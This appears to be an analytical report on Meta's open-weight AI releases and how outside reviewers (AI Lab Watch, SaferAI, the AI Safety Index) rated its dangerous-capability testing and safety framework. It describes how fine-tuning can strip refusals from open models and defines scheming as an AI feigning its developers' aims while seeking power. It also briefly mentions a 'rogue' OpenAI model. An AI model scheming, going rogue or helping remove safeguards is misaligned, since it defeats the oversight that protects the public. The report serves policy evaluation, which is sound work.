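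The example of the computer intruder compares two extremes. For cases between them, Seger and colleagues raised the question of whether defenders can repair systems faster than attackers can exploit them. Hospitals and water companies may have the same model as the attackers and still take months to install a fix. Zuckerberg partly accounted for this problem by proposing that AI companies give the government early access to unfinished models and help it protect critical infrastructure.

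He relied less on the balance of power when discussing biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that there were few precedents for judging the risk, and recommended controls on physical materials and faster development of cures. If "harmful examples" began to emerge, he added, "we should adjust our strategy". That policy might work for a model on a company's servers, but if the harmful example came from an open model, Meta could adjust later releases but not withdraw the one responsible. Meta's April 2026 framework is more cautious than the essay on this point because it requires testing for dangerous abilities before release.

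As a check on his own power, Zuckerberg proposed that Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This partly answers the concern about a single company deciding for everyone, although the directors belong to the same company. Government testers may not provide a second check. The Trump administration had told developers that it would not run its voluntary safety tests on open models, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

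Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, rejected the essay's whole direction. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and urged governments to pause advanced AI development. A pause would also apply to closed models, so his statement was not an objection to publishing weights.

### What evidence would count against each side

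The case for withholding weights would weaken if developers repeatedly retrained their open models for harm and found that the models added little to what attackers already had. OpenAI's gpt-oss study is one such result. The case would weaken further if there were a safeguard that determined fine-tuning could not remove, but Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable one in 2023.

A long period without disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the chance of a catastrophe involving an open model were 20% a year, three years would pass without one about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The models available in those years would also have been less capable than the ones now awaiting release. More frequent, less severe crimes would give a better measure, because analysts could count them and check whether the criminals had used open models.

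The case against open release would be stronger if a well-run uplift study showed that people with a retrained open model do much better at a dangerous task than people with the internet and closed models. Police evidence that attackers turned to an open model after closed ones had refused them would also strengthen it. Such evidence would separate the effect of openness from the effect of AI in general, which an attack with an unidentified model would not do. Better safeguards on closed models would strengthen the case too, since they would widen the difference between what the two kinds of model allow.

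Zuckerberg's version of the argument is harder to test. He accepted that harmful examples involving biology would change Meta's strategy, but he did not specify how many or how serious they would have to be. His prediction about computer security is more definite. It would be wrong if wide access to strong hacking models led to more successful break-ins over several years, even after defenders had time to catch up.

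One incident so far supports him. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, reported in July 2026 that it had used a Chinese open model to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI model, because closed models restrict work on cybersecurity. But a closed developer could meet the same need by giving verified defenders fuller access, the kind of alternative Seger and colleagues recommended. Their argument would be weaker if such schemes turned out to be too slow or too narrow in an emergency.

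The Chinese models also affect how much any one company can achieve by withholding a model. Shevlane and Dafoe begin their analysis by asking whether attackers could get the same capability without the publication. Business Standard reported that by August 2026, open models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek rivalled the best American systems. If Meta had withheld a model no better than those, attackers would have lost little. That reasoning fails for a model that can do something dangerous that no available model can. To find out whether it has such a model, Meta would have to retrain both its own model and its competitors' models to do harm, then test them.

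## Zach Stein-Perlman's reviews of Meta's evaluations

In September 2025 Meta compared a small new open model for writing and analysing code with three models that people could already download, but it did not retrain any of them for harm. Song, Ney and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, concluded that the new model posed no frontier risks beyond those that already existed. They left out retraining because they assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had also worked on the Cambridge review, called this reasoning "totally wrong".

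By then he had been assessing AI companies for more than a year. His website AI Lab Watch scores them on how well they prepare for extreme risks. In May 2025 he added AI Safety Claims Analysis, which examines whether companies' test results support their safety claims. He last updated both sites in September 2025, so neither covers Meta's 2026 framework or Muse Spark.

### Meta's score on AI Lab Watch

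On AI Lab Watch (2025), as of 13 July, Stein-Perlman gave Meta 5% overall, the fourth-highest score of seven companies. Anthropic had 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Meta's 5% is the sum of its category scores, each multiplied by the category's weight.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Points towards Meta's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
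| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 32% | 1% | 0.3 |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 37% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 32% | 0% | 0 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

"Scheming" here means that an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while working to gain power. Meta earned about 85% of its points for safety research. Meta, xAI and Microsoft each scored 1% for risk assessment, the category that covers dangerous capability evaluations and uplift studies. If Meta had matched Anthropic in that category alone, its total would have risen to about 16%, almost level with OpenAI's.

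Penalties for open release explain little of Meta's 2025 score, though a reader had complained about them in Stein-Perlman's earlier scorecard. The misuse and security categories favour companies that keep their models on their own servers, but the highest scores were only 12% for misuse and 5% for security. Meta would have gained about two points by matching them.

Stein-Perlman described the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers", though he thought them much better than any existing alternative. A two-point gap between Meta and xAI therefore means very little. The gap in risk assessment is harder to attribute to subjective judgment, because the three leading companies scored between 29% and 44%.

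### Llama 3 and the hacking tests

Stein-Perlman had explained what he expected of an evaluation in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, which he published on 23 September 2024. He wanted developers to publish their results and methods, and to test a version of the model that does not refuse requests. He also wanted them to give the model tools and several attempts, read the transcripts to find trivial failures, and let outside evaluators test the model before release.

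Stein-Perlman ranked Google DeepMind first, with OpenAI and Anthropic close behind. Meta was far behind them but well ahead of everyone else. He credited Meta with running some evaluations when xAI and Amazon seemed to be running none. But he thought Meta covered too few threats, left out details of its methods and results, and made very little effort to bring out its models' abilities.

His best evidence for the complaint about effort came from Google. Meta had developed a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval. After models did badly on the second version, Meta concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence for now. Google researchers then reran the tests in a project called Naptime. They let the model reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one class of tests rose from 5% to 100%.

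Stein-Perlman thought the model was not dangerous, but he objected that Meta had drawn a conclusion its tests could not support. If users can turn almost complete failure into complete success with ordinary techniques, the original low score is weak evidence of what they will be able to do. In CyberSecEval 3, the version used for Llama 3, Meta listed the missing techniques as a limitation but did not apply them.

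Stein-Perlman had less to say about Meta's two uplift studies. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a hacking study in which Meta measured how much the model helped novices and experts carry out simulated attacks. He wrote that he did not know how good this study was. On the chemical and biological study, he noted that the scenarios lasted six hours, that Meta gave few details and that it had not reported results. Meta had reported finding no significant uplift, so he presumably meant that it had not published the figures behind that conclusion.

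Meta also measured how often Llama 3 complied with harmful requests. The largest version, for example, complied with 10.4% of prompts asking it to run malicious code. Stein-Perlman considered such figures almost irrelevant to the risk from an open model, because users can bypass its refusals.

Stein-Perlman based his review on companies' own reports and did not examine individual test questions. He said he hadn't worked out which evaluations were good and hadn't read Meta's automated hacking tests carefully. He endorsed his ranking only "weakly". The Google result is stronger evidence than the ranking because it came from an experiment.

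One reader of the review added that an open model could become much more capable after its release than Meta's evaluations had indicated. Developers were then beginning to train models to reason at length before answering, and someone else could add this training to a model that Meta had released without it.

### The untold results of Llama 4

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. Stein-Perlman's main comment on Meta's testing plans was that the framework gave "no details on risk assessment". Meta described the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and set a threshold for cyberattacks that he thought was very high, but outsiders could not tell what evidence would show that a model had reached a threshold.

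He also noticed that Meta would judge a model's uplift against existing resources, including other available AI models. If an existing model was dangerous in the same way, Meta could release its own. He called this a loophole, although Kapoor and colleagues would have called the same comparison a measure of marginal risk. Meta relied on this comparison for Code World Model seven months later.

On 9 June 2025 Stein-Perlman published a critique of the evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He complained that these companies reported high scores without explaining why the models were still safe. For example, OpenAI's o3 had matched or beaten human experts on most of its biology tests, and OpenAI had not explained what result would have changed its conclusion.

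Stein-Perlman gave Meta less attention. He repeated his criticism of its hacking tests, including the rise from 5% to 100%, and mentioned Llama 4 only in a footnote. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber risks, he wrote, but it had not shared the results. He later added that the model card did not state what the tests indicated about chemical and biological weapons, though Meta had given its conclusion on hacking.

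Companies that published more received more criticism because outsiders had more to check. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared spring 2025 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. These reports were among the most detailed available, but the paper found room for improvement in all three. Meta released Llama 4 that same spring but had given outsiders no figures that they could compare with such a standard.

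Meta later published some figures for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, because it used Maverick as a comparison for Code World Model. They are in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a copy, dated 11 May 2026, of the September 2025 report. On questions about solving practical problems in molecular biology, Maverick scored 41.8% and expert biologists scored 33%, a difference larger than the margin of error. Maverick also scored above the experts on virology and on human pathogens, but those differences could have been due to chance.

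Stein-Perlman had asked OpenAI to explain results like these. If Meta had published similar scores with Llama 4 in April 2025, outsiders could have asked why a model that outscored biologists was safe to give away. The scores do not show that Llama 4 could help someone make a weapon, because choosing the right answer to an expert's question is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work.

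### The assumption about malicious users

Meta published Code World Model on 24 September 2025 under a licence for noncommercial research. Stein-Perlman called the accompanying evaluation report the best Meta had published, but he still thought the tests were mediocre and Meta's work was worse than its leading competitors'.

Stein-Perlman objected mainly to Meta's reason for leaving out malicious fine-tuning. Meta had considered the abilities of a typical malicious user, but he argued that it needed to consider those of the most skilled person who might alter the model and share it. Anyone skilled enough to remove the model's refusals or teach it a dangerous skill can publish the altered version, which everyone else can then use without knowing how to train a model.

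Even if such people are very rare, a popular model is likely to reach one. Suppose 50,000 people download it and one in 10,000 has both the skill and the wish to make a harmful version. The chance that the downloaders include at least one such person is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or more than 99%. The numbers are invented, but the chance stays high for a wide range of values.

Meta's history supports the objection, since the first LLaMA leaked within days and became the basis of Alpaca. Meta's *Code World Model License* lists code for fine-tuning among the materials it covers. Meta asked people for contact details before they could download Code World Model, which might discourage a researcher with a reputation to lose from passing on a copy but would not stop someone using a false name.

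Stein-Perlman doubted, however, that removing refusals would change Meta's results much, since many of its tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks and models seldom refuse those. Meta's figures support his view. Meta found few refusals overall, and the highest rates it gave, 3% to 4%, were for an OpenAI model on two biology tests. Meta also wrote in the model card that it had not aligned Code World Model on content risks, so the model probably had few refusals to remove.

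In the hacking tests, OpenAI's model sometimes gave general advice instead of carrying out the attack, possibly because of its safety training. That would have lowered its score and made Code World Model look more capable by comparison, so removing the refusals from both models would probably have strengthened Meta's case.

The omission of training in new skills is a more serious gap. Stein-Perlman admitted that he didn't know how much it mattered, because people could also retrain existing open models. Meta's conclusion would still hold if Code World Model gained no more from such training than its best competitor. But suppose Code World Model scored 25 on a hacking test and a competitor scored 28, and the same training raised Code World Model to 60 and the competitor to 45. Comparing them only before training would then have led to the wrong conclusion.

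There are reasons to expect either result. Code World Model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the competitors that scored best had about 120 billion and 480 billion. It therefore needs less memory, so more people have the equipment to retrain it. However, a smaller model usually has less room for new knowledge, and Code World Model started well behind in biology. Meta could have found out by retraining it and at least one competitor on the same material.

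OpenAI had already done such training on its own open model, gpt-oss. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered urgent. OpenAI ran malicious fine-tuning experiments partly in response to METR and other outside reviewers. Meta cited OpenAI's work when it called fine-tuning a valuable future direction, so it knew another company had found such a test feasible.

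According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice also requires its signatories to use testing methods, such as fine-tuning, that match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. The code applies only to companies that sign it, but it shows that Stein-Perlman was not alone in asking for this kind of testing.

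His earlier standard was less definite. In 2024 he included general fine-tuning, such as training a model to use tools better, among the basic techniques, but called training on tasks similar to the test a "bonus". A reader replied that such training was a standard way to find a model's maximum ability. But Stein-Perlman had also written that the effort needed depends on how much access users get and whether the developer can correct mistakes after release. Open release gives users the most access and makes mistakes hardest to correct, so by that standard Meta should have done more.

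### Whether being weaker than other models is enough

Stein-Perlman conceded that the weakness of Meta's tests might not matter, because Meta had stopped trying to prove that its model lacked dangerous abilities and was instead trying to prove that it was less capable than other models anyone could download. *CWM* (2025), the technical paper on the model, gives the same reason for releasing it.

A test can serve this purpose without measuring a model's full ability, because the ranking stays correct if poor methods lower every model's score by the same amount. Here are some of the results Meta published. Qwen3-Coder is a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the expert scores come from human specialists.

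| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on hacking | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% | – |
| Capture-the-flag challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 | – |
| Machines fully taken over, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Meta's own software attacks completed, of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Virology problems | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% | 22.0% |
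| Work with human pathogens | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology problems | 32.7% | 41.8% | 38.5% | 47.4% | 33.0% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% | – |

On each of these tests, at least one of the other three models did at least as well as Code World Model. This would be true even without Llama 4, so the argument does not depend on Meta's own earlier release having been safe. Meta also tried several sets of instructions to get the best performance from the models, and allowed long answers to avoid cutting their reasoning short.

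The biology results support the concession well. Code World Model scored 17 points below gpt-oss on virology, more than the margins of error could explain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI found gpt-oss only 1.2 percentage points behind its best closed model on biological troubleshooting and practical know-how, and that leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Someone looking for help with a virus would have had little reason to choose Code World Model in its original form.

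The biology scores also show why Meta needed the comparison. Code World Model did about as well as the human experts on three of the tests, so Meta could not easily have argued that it lacked relevant knowledge. Meta's case for release relied on the fact that more knowledgeable models were already available. That is a reasonable argument about marginal risk, even if publishing those other models was a mistake, because a weaker model does not raise the highest level of ability available.

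The evidence is weaker on hacking, the subject closest to the one Code World Model was built for. Code World Model solved just one fewer capture-the-flag challenge than the best competitor. None of the four models took over a machine, so that result cannot rank them. Meta also recorded how many of the steps towards a takeover each model completed. Code World Model averaged 41%, about the same as gpt-oss and well below the 54% of the other two.

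Meta gave the models 15 minutes per attempt and only two basic tools, a command line and the Python programming language. It found that more time rarely helped, but acknowledged that better tools might bring out abilities its tests had missed. Google's rerun of CyberSecEval 2 had shown how much difference tools can make. Better tools might not help all four models equally, since a model trained especially to work with code might benefit more than a general one.

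Stein-Perlman was right that weaker tests can be enough for a comparison, but they still have to distinguish the models, and Meta's hacking tests barely did. His fine-tuning objection also limits his concession, because a ranking of unaltered models supports a release only if it would stay roughly the same after people retrained them.

Stein-Perlman wrote in June 2025 that he did not expect companies' evaluation results to have much influence on their safeguards or release decisions. He read the reports mainly as modest evidence of how competent a company was at safety, and Meta's improvement since Llama 4 hardly changed his overall opinion of the company.

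### Meta's position on fine-tuning

Meta came closest to replying in its Code World Model report, where it conceded that a more comprehensive evaluation of hacking would include malicious fine-tuning and promised such results in future reports. Its only defense of the omission was its assumption about the user's expertise, and it did not discuss the possibility that an expert might share an altered model.

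Meta dropped that assumption in its April 2026 framework, which requires testers to consider an adversary who retrains an open model. This is essentially what Stein-Perlman had asked for, although his comment may not have influenced the change. The copy of the Code World Model report dated five weeks later still contains the old assumption, word for word, and still describes fine-tuning as something Meta intends to explore. Meta may have reissued the old text, since the report also still cites the 2025 framework, which Meta had already replaced.

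## SaferAI's ratings of Meta's safety framework

Stein-Perlman complained that Meta's Frontier AI Framework gave no details on risk assessment. Five months after Meta published it, the French non-profit SaferAI gave Meta the highest score of five companies for risk analysis and evaluation, based on the same document. SaferAI was looking for written commitments. It gave Meta 90% for describing the disasters it wanted to prevent and 90% for promising to stop developing a model that could cause them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). But it gave Meta 0% for numerical thresholds, because Meta had set no test result that would show when a model had become that dangerous.

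### How SaferAI scores a framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight.

- Risk identification covers which dangers a company considers, whether it searches for new ones, and whether it works out how each could lead to harm.
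- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which findings would oblige it to act.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and the repeated testing that would reveal a more dangerous model or a failing safeguard.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits the process.

The raters score a company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework does not mention the practice, 50% means it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it could hardly do better. They score "we may" lower than "we will" because nobody can hold a company to something it only said it might do. They then take a weighted average of the scores. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, a second scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

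A company can earn a high mark for a test it has not yet run. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% on the frequency of testing because it specified testing every three months or after a sixfold rise in a model's performance. OpenAI scored 90% on elicitation for describing several ways of bringing out a model's abilities. Neither score measures how well the company tested its models.

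Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A company could score well for setting a threshold even if it were too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also break its promises. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company with good private practices but a framework with little detail would score too low.

SaferAI chose to grade promises because a company may never repeat an experiment described in a research paper, whereas a framework is a continuing commitment. Frameworks are also becoming legally enforceable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear.

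The percentages are low partly because SaferAI deliberately set a standard above current practice. None of the twelve companies it rated in the paper scored above 35%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would have scored only 51%.

### Meta's scores since 2024

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, four months before Meta had a framework. Its researchers examined how six companies looked for flaws in their models, analysed threats and planned to reduce them, as Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024). SaferAI rated Anthropic highest, at 2.2 points out of 5, which it called "moderate". It called Meta, Mistral and xAI "very weak". Journalists later gave Meta's score as 14%, which corresponds to 0.7 points.

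One of SaferAI's main funders was the investor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The two organisations use different methods, but because they share a backer, agreement between their ratings is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

By July 2025, Meta's score had risen to 22%. TIME reported the totals in the table below. The scores for three of the four groups come from the Future of Life Institute's sheets.

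| Company | Total | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 28% | 26% | 48% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 27% | 34% | 38% |
| Meta | 22% | 33% | 36% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 17% | 31% | 16% |
| xAI | 18% | 5% | 31% | 23% |

SaferAI changed its method between the two ratings, so the rise from 14% to 22% does not measure how much Meta's practice improved. In 2024 the raters considered everything a company had published, including model cards and research papers, but by July 2025 they considered only frameworks. Meta's Llama 3 uplift studies could therefore count toward the first rating but not the second, and its framework did not yet exist at the time of the first. SaferAI's researchers told TIME that the criteria had also become more detailed, which accounted for some of the differences.

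Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in 2024, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). It then fell behind. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google DeepMind did some good safety research but that its policies contained few solid commitments. Meta overtook it by writing a firmer document, which is an achievement but is little evidence of which company tested its models better.

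Meta came last of the five on governance. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) gives it 75% for its procedure for deciding whether a model may proceed, but 0% for board oversight and 0% for a culture in which staff can speak up. As a listed American company, Meta has an audit committee and a complaints procedure, but it had not given either a role in the framework. A year later Zuckerberg proposed that the independent directors review releases, which would fill the gap in board oversight.

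SaferAI extended the comparison to twelve companies in a paper by Stelling and colleagues that appeared in December 2025 and was revised in March 2026. Meta came fourth with 21%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, and Stelling and colleagues disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. G42's lead over Meta came from its governance score. On the other three groups, Meta averaged 23%, the same as Google DeepMind, and G42 averaged 20%.

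The twelve companies were those that had kept a promise, made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, to publish a safety framework. Mistral had made the promise but not kept it, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made it nor published a framework. Meta had therefore gone further than several of the other best-known developers of open models.

Both scores, 22% and 21%, are for the 2025 framework, which Meta replaced in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits the new framework with more detail on risk identification, a category Meta already led in July 2025.

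### Where the 33% came from

Meta's lead came from one component. The weights and scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification*, and each "points" entry is the weight multiplied by the score.

| Component | Weight | Meta's score | Meta's points | Anthropic's score | Anthropic's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering known risks | 40% | 13% | 5 | 30% | 12 |
| Looking for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
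| Risk modelling | 40% | 69% | 28 | 41% | 16 |
| Total | 100% | | 33 | | 28 |

Risk modelling means working out, step by step, how a danger could turn into actual harm. Meta's 69% is itself an average. It earned 90% for publishing its risk models, 58% for its method and 50% for having outsiders validate the models, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%:

(0.4 × 90) + (0.4 × 58) + (0.2 × 50) ≈ 69

With Anthropic's 41% for risk modelling, Meta would have scored about 21% on the whole group and dropped to third place.

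The 13% score for known risks combines 25% for coverage with 0% for explaining omissions. Meta had covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but gave no adequate reason for leaving out other dangers that researchers discuss, such as people losing control of an AI system. Meta added that danger to the framework in 2026.

In open-ended red teaming, testers look for unknown risks by exploring a model without a list of dangers to check. Meta scored 0% because it had not committed to doing this, but hardly any other company had either. The best of the five companies scored 3%, and none of the twelve in the later paper scored more than 10%.

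SaferAI's weighting therefore let Meta lead the group by describing a few dangers well. Testers can use a scenario that specifies each step of an attack to work out which abilities to test. But these descriptions don't help with dangers Meta left out, and a company that publishes its models' weights has particular reason to worry about uses nobody has listed.

### Disasters as thresholds

Meta began its 2025 framework by identifying the disasters it had to prevent. Its staff then wrote scenarios that could lead to each disaster and listed the AI capabilities that would make those scenarios possible.

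One of these outcomes was the automated takeover of a large company's network that had every security update installed and required more than a password to log in. In this scenario, a model would break in, move between machines, and steal data or demand a ransom, all far more cheaply or quickly than criminals for hire. One ability that would make this possible was solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as reliably as a professional. Another outcome was widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

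Meta used these scenarios to decide who could access a model and whether to develop it further. A model was a "critical" risk if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario and Meta could not reduce that risk. In that case Meta would stop development and limit access to a few experts. A model was a "high" risk if it would significantly help someone carry out a scenario but not fully enable it. Meta would not release such a model until safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate".

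In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy found it refreshing that Meta, after campaigning for open-source AI, admitted that some models may be too dangerous to release. The group added that publishing the document was not entirely voluntary, because Meta had promised at Seoul to define intolerable risks. It also criticised what it called "concerning omissions and ambiguities".

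There is a good case for starting from disaster scenarios, as Meta did, because they make the connection between ability and harm explicit and let experts dispute each step. A model's score of 80% on a virology exam means little until someone explains what a person could do with the model's help. The word "uniquely" follows the same reasoning as Kapoor and colleagues' concept of marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

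### The objection that Meta would act too late

A model can make an attack much more likely to succeed without helping with every step. Suppose an attack has five steps and a group has a 50% chance of completing each one, so it succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A model that raises the chance to 90% on four of the steps, but doesn't help with the fifth, raises the group's overall chance to about 33% (0.9⁴ × 0.5). The group is about ten times as likely to succeed, but one could argue that the model does not enable the scenario, because the group must still complete the fifth step alone.

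Stelling and colleagues raise a version of this objection. They note that Meta would design new tests for a newly discovered danger only if a model could enable a scenario from end to end, which they call a high bar that may miss harmful abilities below it. They also write that Meta's threshold "triggers only if" a model would uniquely enable a scenario. That is accurate for stopping development, but it omits the "high" level for release decisions, which should have kept the model in the example off the internet.

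How much protection the "high" level gave depended on what Meta meant by "significant", which the company did not quantify. Stelling and colleagues complain that Meta did not define "moderate" either. Two honest teams could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions about release, and an outsider could not show that either had broken the rule.

xAI's experience shows the value of numbers. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded them on hacking tests, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues could point this out only because xAI had once written the thresholds down. Nobody could catch Meta in the same way.

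The outcomes also set a demanding standard. A model that could break into poorly maintained networks, but not a fully updated one, would not meet Meta's network scenario as written. Many hospitals and small firms don't install updates promptly, so an attacker with such a model could still do them serious harm. Meta could reply that this harm would not be catastrophic, or that existing tools already cause it. The first reply gets weaker as the number of such networks an attacker can break into at once increases.

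The word "uniquely" also kept open the loophole that Stein-Perlman had noticed, in which two companies with equally capable models could each cite the other's model as a reason to proceed. Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for every company that measures itself against competitors. They found similar clauses in the policies of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards on these grounds, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

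METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cannot settle the dispute, because it records which elements each of the twelve policies contains but does not score them. It lists Meta among nine companies with capability thresholds. That is a useful minimum, since Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA are not on the list, but it does not show whether Meta's thresholds would work in time. METR also observes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Meta's preference for descriptions over numbers was therefore typical. SaferAI gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less on numerical thresholds.

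### The same document, marked twice

Only xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working. Meta's stayed the same, but several of its scores were much lower in the paper than in the July sheets.

| What SaferAI looked for in Meta's framework | July 2025 | Paper, revised March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk models | 90% | 50% |
| A precise method of risk modelling | 75% | 50% |
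| Outside validation of risk models | 50% | 25% |
| A description of the risk Meta would not accept | 90% | 75% |
| A reasoned link between thresholds and safeguards | 50% | 25% |
| A commitment to stop development | 90% | 50% |

The raters had tightened some of the criteria. Several that had referred to "most" risks in July referred to "all" risks in the paper. That does not explain the fall from 90% to 50% on published risk models, because the July wording of that criterion already referred to all the risks a company had identified. The raters also rechecked the scores for consistency whenever a company revised its framework. They now had twelve documents to compare instead of five, which may have made a scenario they had considered thorough seem less so.

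Stelling and colleagues considered Meta's commitment to stop development clear, but objected that the phrase "uniquely enable" defined the danger relative to abilities that already existed. The criterion for this commitment is worth 3.25% of the final score (20% of a part that makes up 65% of its group, which is a quarter of the total). Meta's score on the criterion fell from 90% to 50%, which lowered its total score by 1.3 points. In the paper, Meta was only one point ahead of Google DeepMind.

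The paper gives two totals for Meta, 21% in the main text and 22% in an appendix. The appendix apparently gives Meta 75% on this criterion, which would explain the difference.

Meta's total score hardly changed between July and the paper, although its score fell from 33% to 23% on risk identification and from 36% to 27% on risk analysis and evaluation. The four groups count equally, so the July total of 22% and the three scores in the July sheets imply only about 4% for risk treatment, unless the sheets and the total come from slightly different versions of the ratings. The paper gives Meta 20% for risk treatment. If the 4% is right, SaferAI changed its assessment of where the same document was strong, and the average stayed nearly the same by coincidence.

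Meta's lead of one or two points over Google DeepMind is therefore no evidence that it had the better framework. Meta trailed the two leaders by more than ten points, which is much larger than any of these changes to its total. Its governance score was 15% both times.

Other raters, including AI Lab Watch and the expert panel of the AI Safety Index, placed Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group measured. In their own ratings, they gave Meta credit for explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring after release, and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other raters also counted safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind had more to show.

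### Open release in SaferAI's criteria

None of SaferAI's criteria deducts points for publishing weights, but some favour companies that don't publish them. One set covers protecting weights from theft. Amazon scored 74% on it, with nearly three pages on measures such as named encryption standards, while Meta scored 10%. Another set covers safeguards against misuse, such as filters and user monitoring.

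These two sets each make up about 4.4% of the total. If Meta had matched Amazon on the first and the best companies on the second, it would have gained at most about four points and finished with about 25%, eight points behind OpenAI. Open release can therefore explain only a small part of Meta's low score.

Openness does not fully explain even those four points, because a company that intends to publish a model still needs to protect it from theft until it knows whether the model is safe to publish. Meta scored 75% for specifying how tightly it would restrict access at each level of risk, but it lost points for not describing the security measures that would enforce those restrictions.

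SaferAI's criteria may have been too lenient in scoring Meta's commitments to look for new dangers after release. Meta scored higher on these than any other company, with 50% for the process and 75% for feeding the findings back into its risk assessments. Because Meta released Llama openly, it could use what it learned only to improve the next model, but SaferAI applied the same criterion to companies that can withdraw their models.

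The criteria on testing have a similar limitation. SaferAI asks whether testers draw out as much capability from a model as attackers could, and whether a company allows for improvements made after training, including fine-tuning. These questions matter for any developer, but more for one whose users can retrain the model. SaferAI gives them no extra weight in that case.

### Meta's response

TIME's coverage of the two ratings and Semafor's coverage of the second include no reply from Meta. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the reports did not take into account all of the company's safety efforts. Meta could have made the same objection by citing its uplift studies, although SaferAI would presumably have answered that it was grading promises about future models.

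Meta came closest to answering this criticism when it changed the wording in the framework that replaced the one SaferAI rated. It now requires safeguards when a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which the model in the five-step example would almost certainly do. Meta has not said that SaferAI's criticism prompted the change, and "substantially" leaves its staff nearly as much room for judgement as "significant" did.

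## The AI Safety Index in 2024 and 2025

A panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's scores for Meta for one of the six grades in the July 2025 AI Safety Index. The other five covered Meta's tests, its models' behaviour, its plans for controlling superhuman AI, its governance, and what it told the public. In the first edition, published in December 2024, Meta ranked last of six companies. It ranked fifth of seven in July 2025 and sixth of eight in December 2025. On risk assessment alone, it ranked slightly higher in each edition, at joint fourth, fourth and joint fifth.

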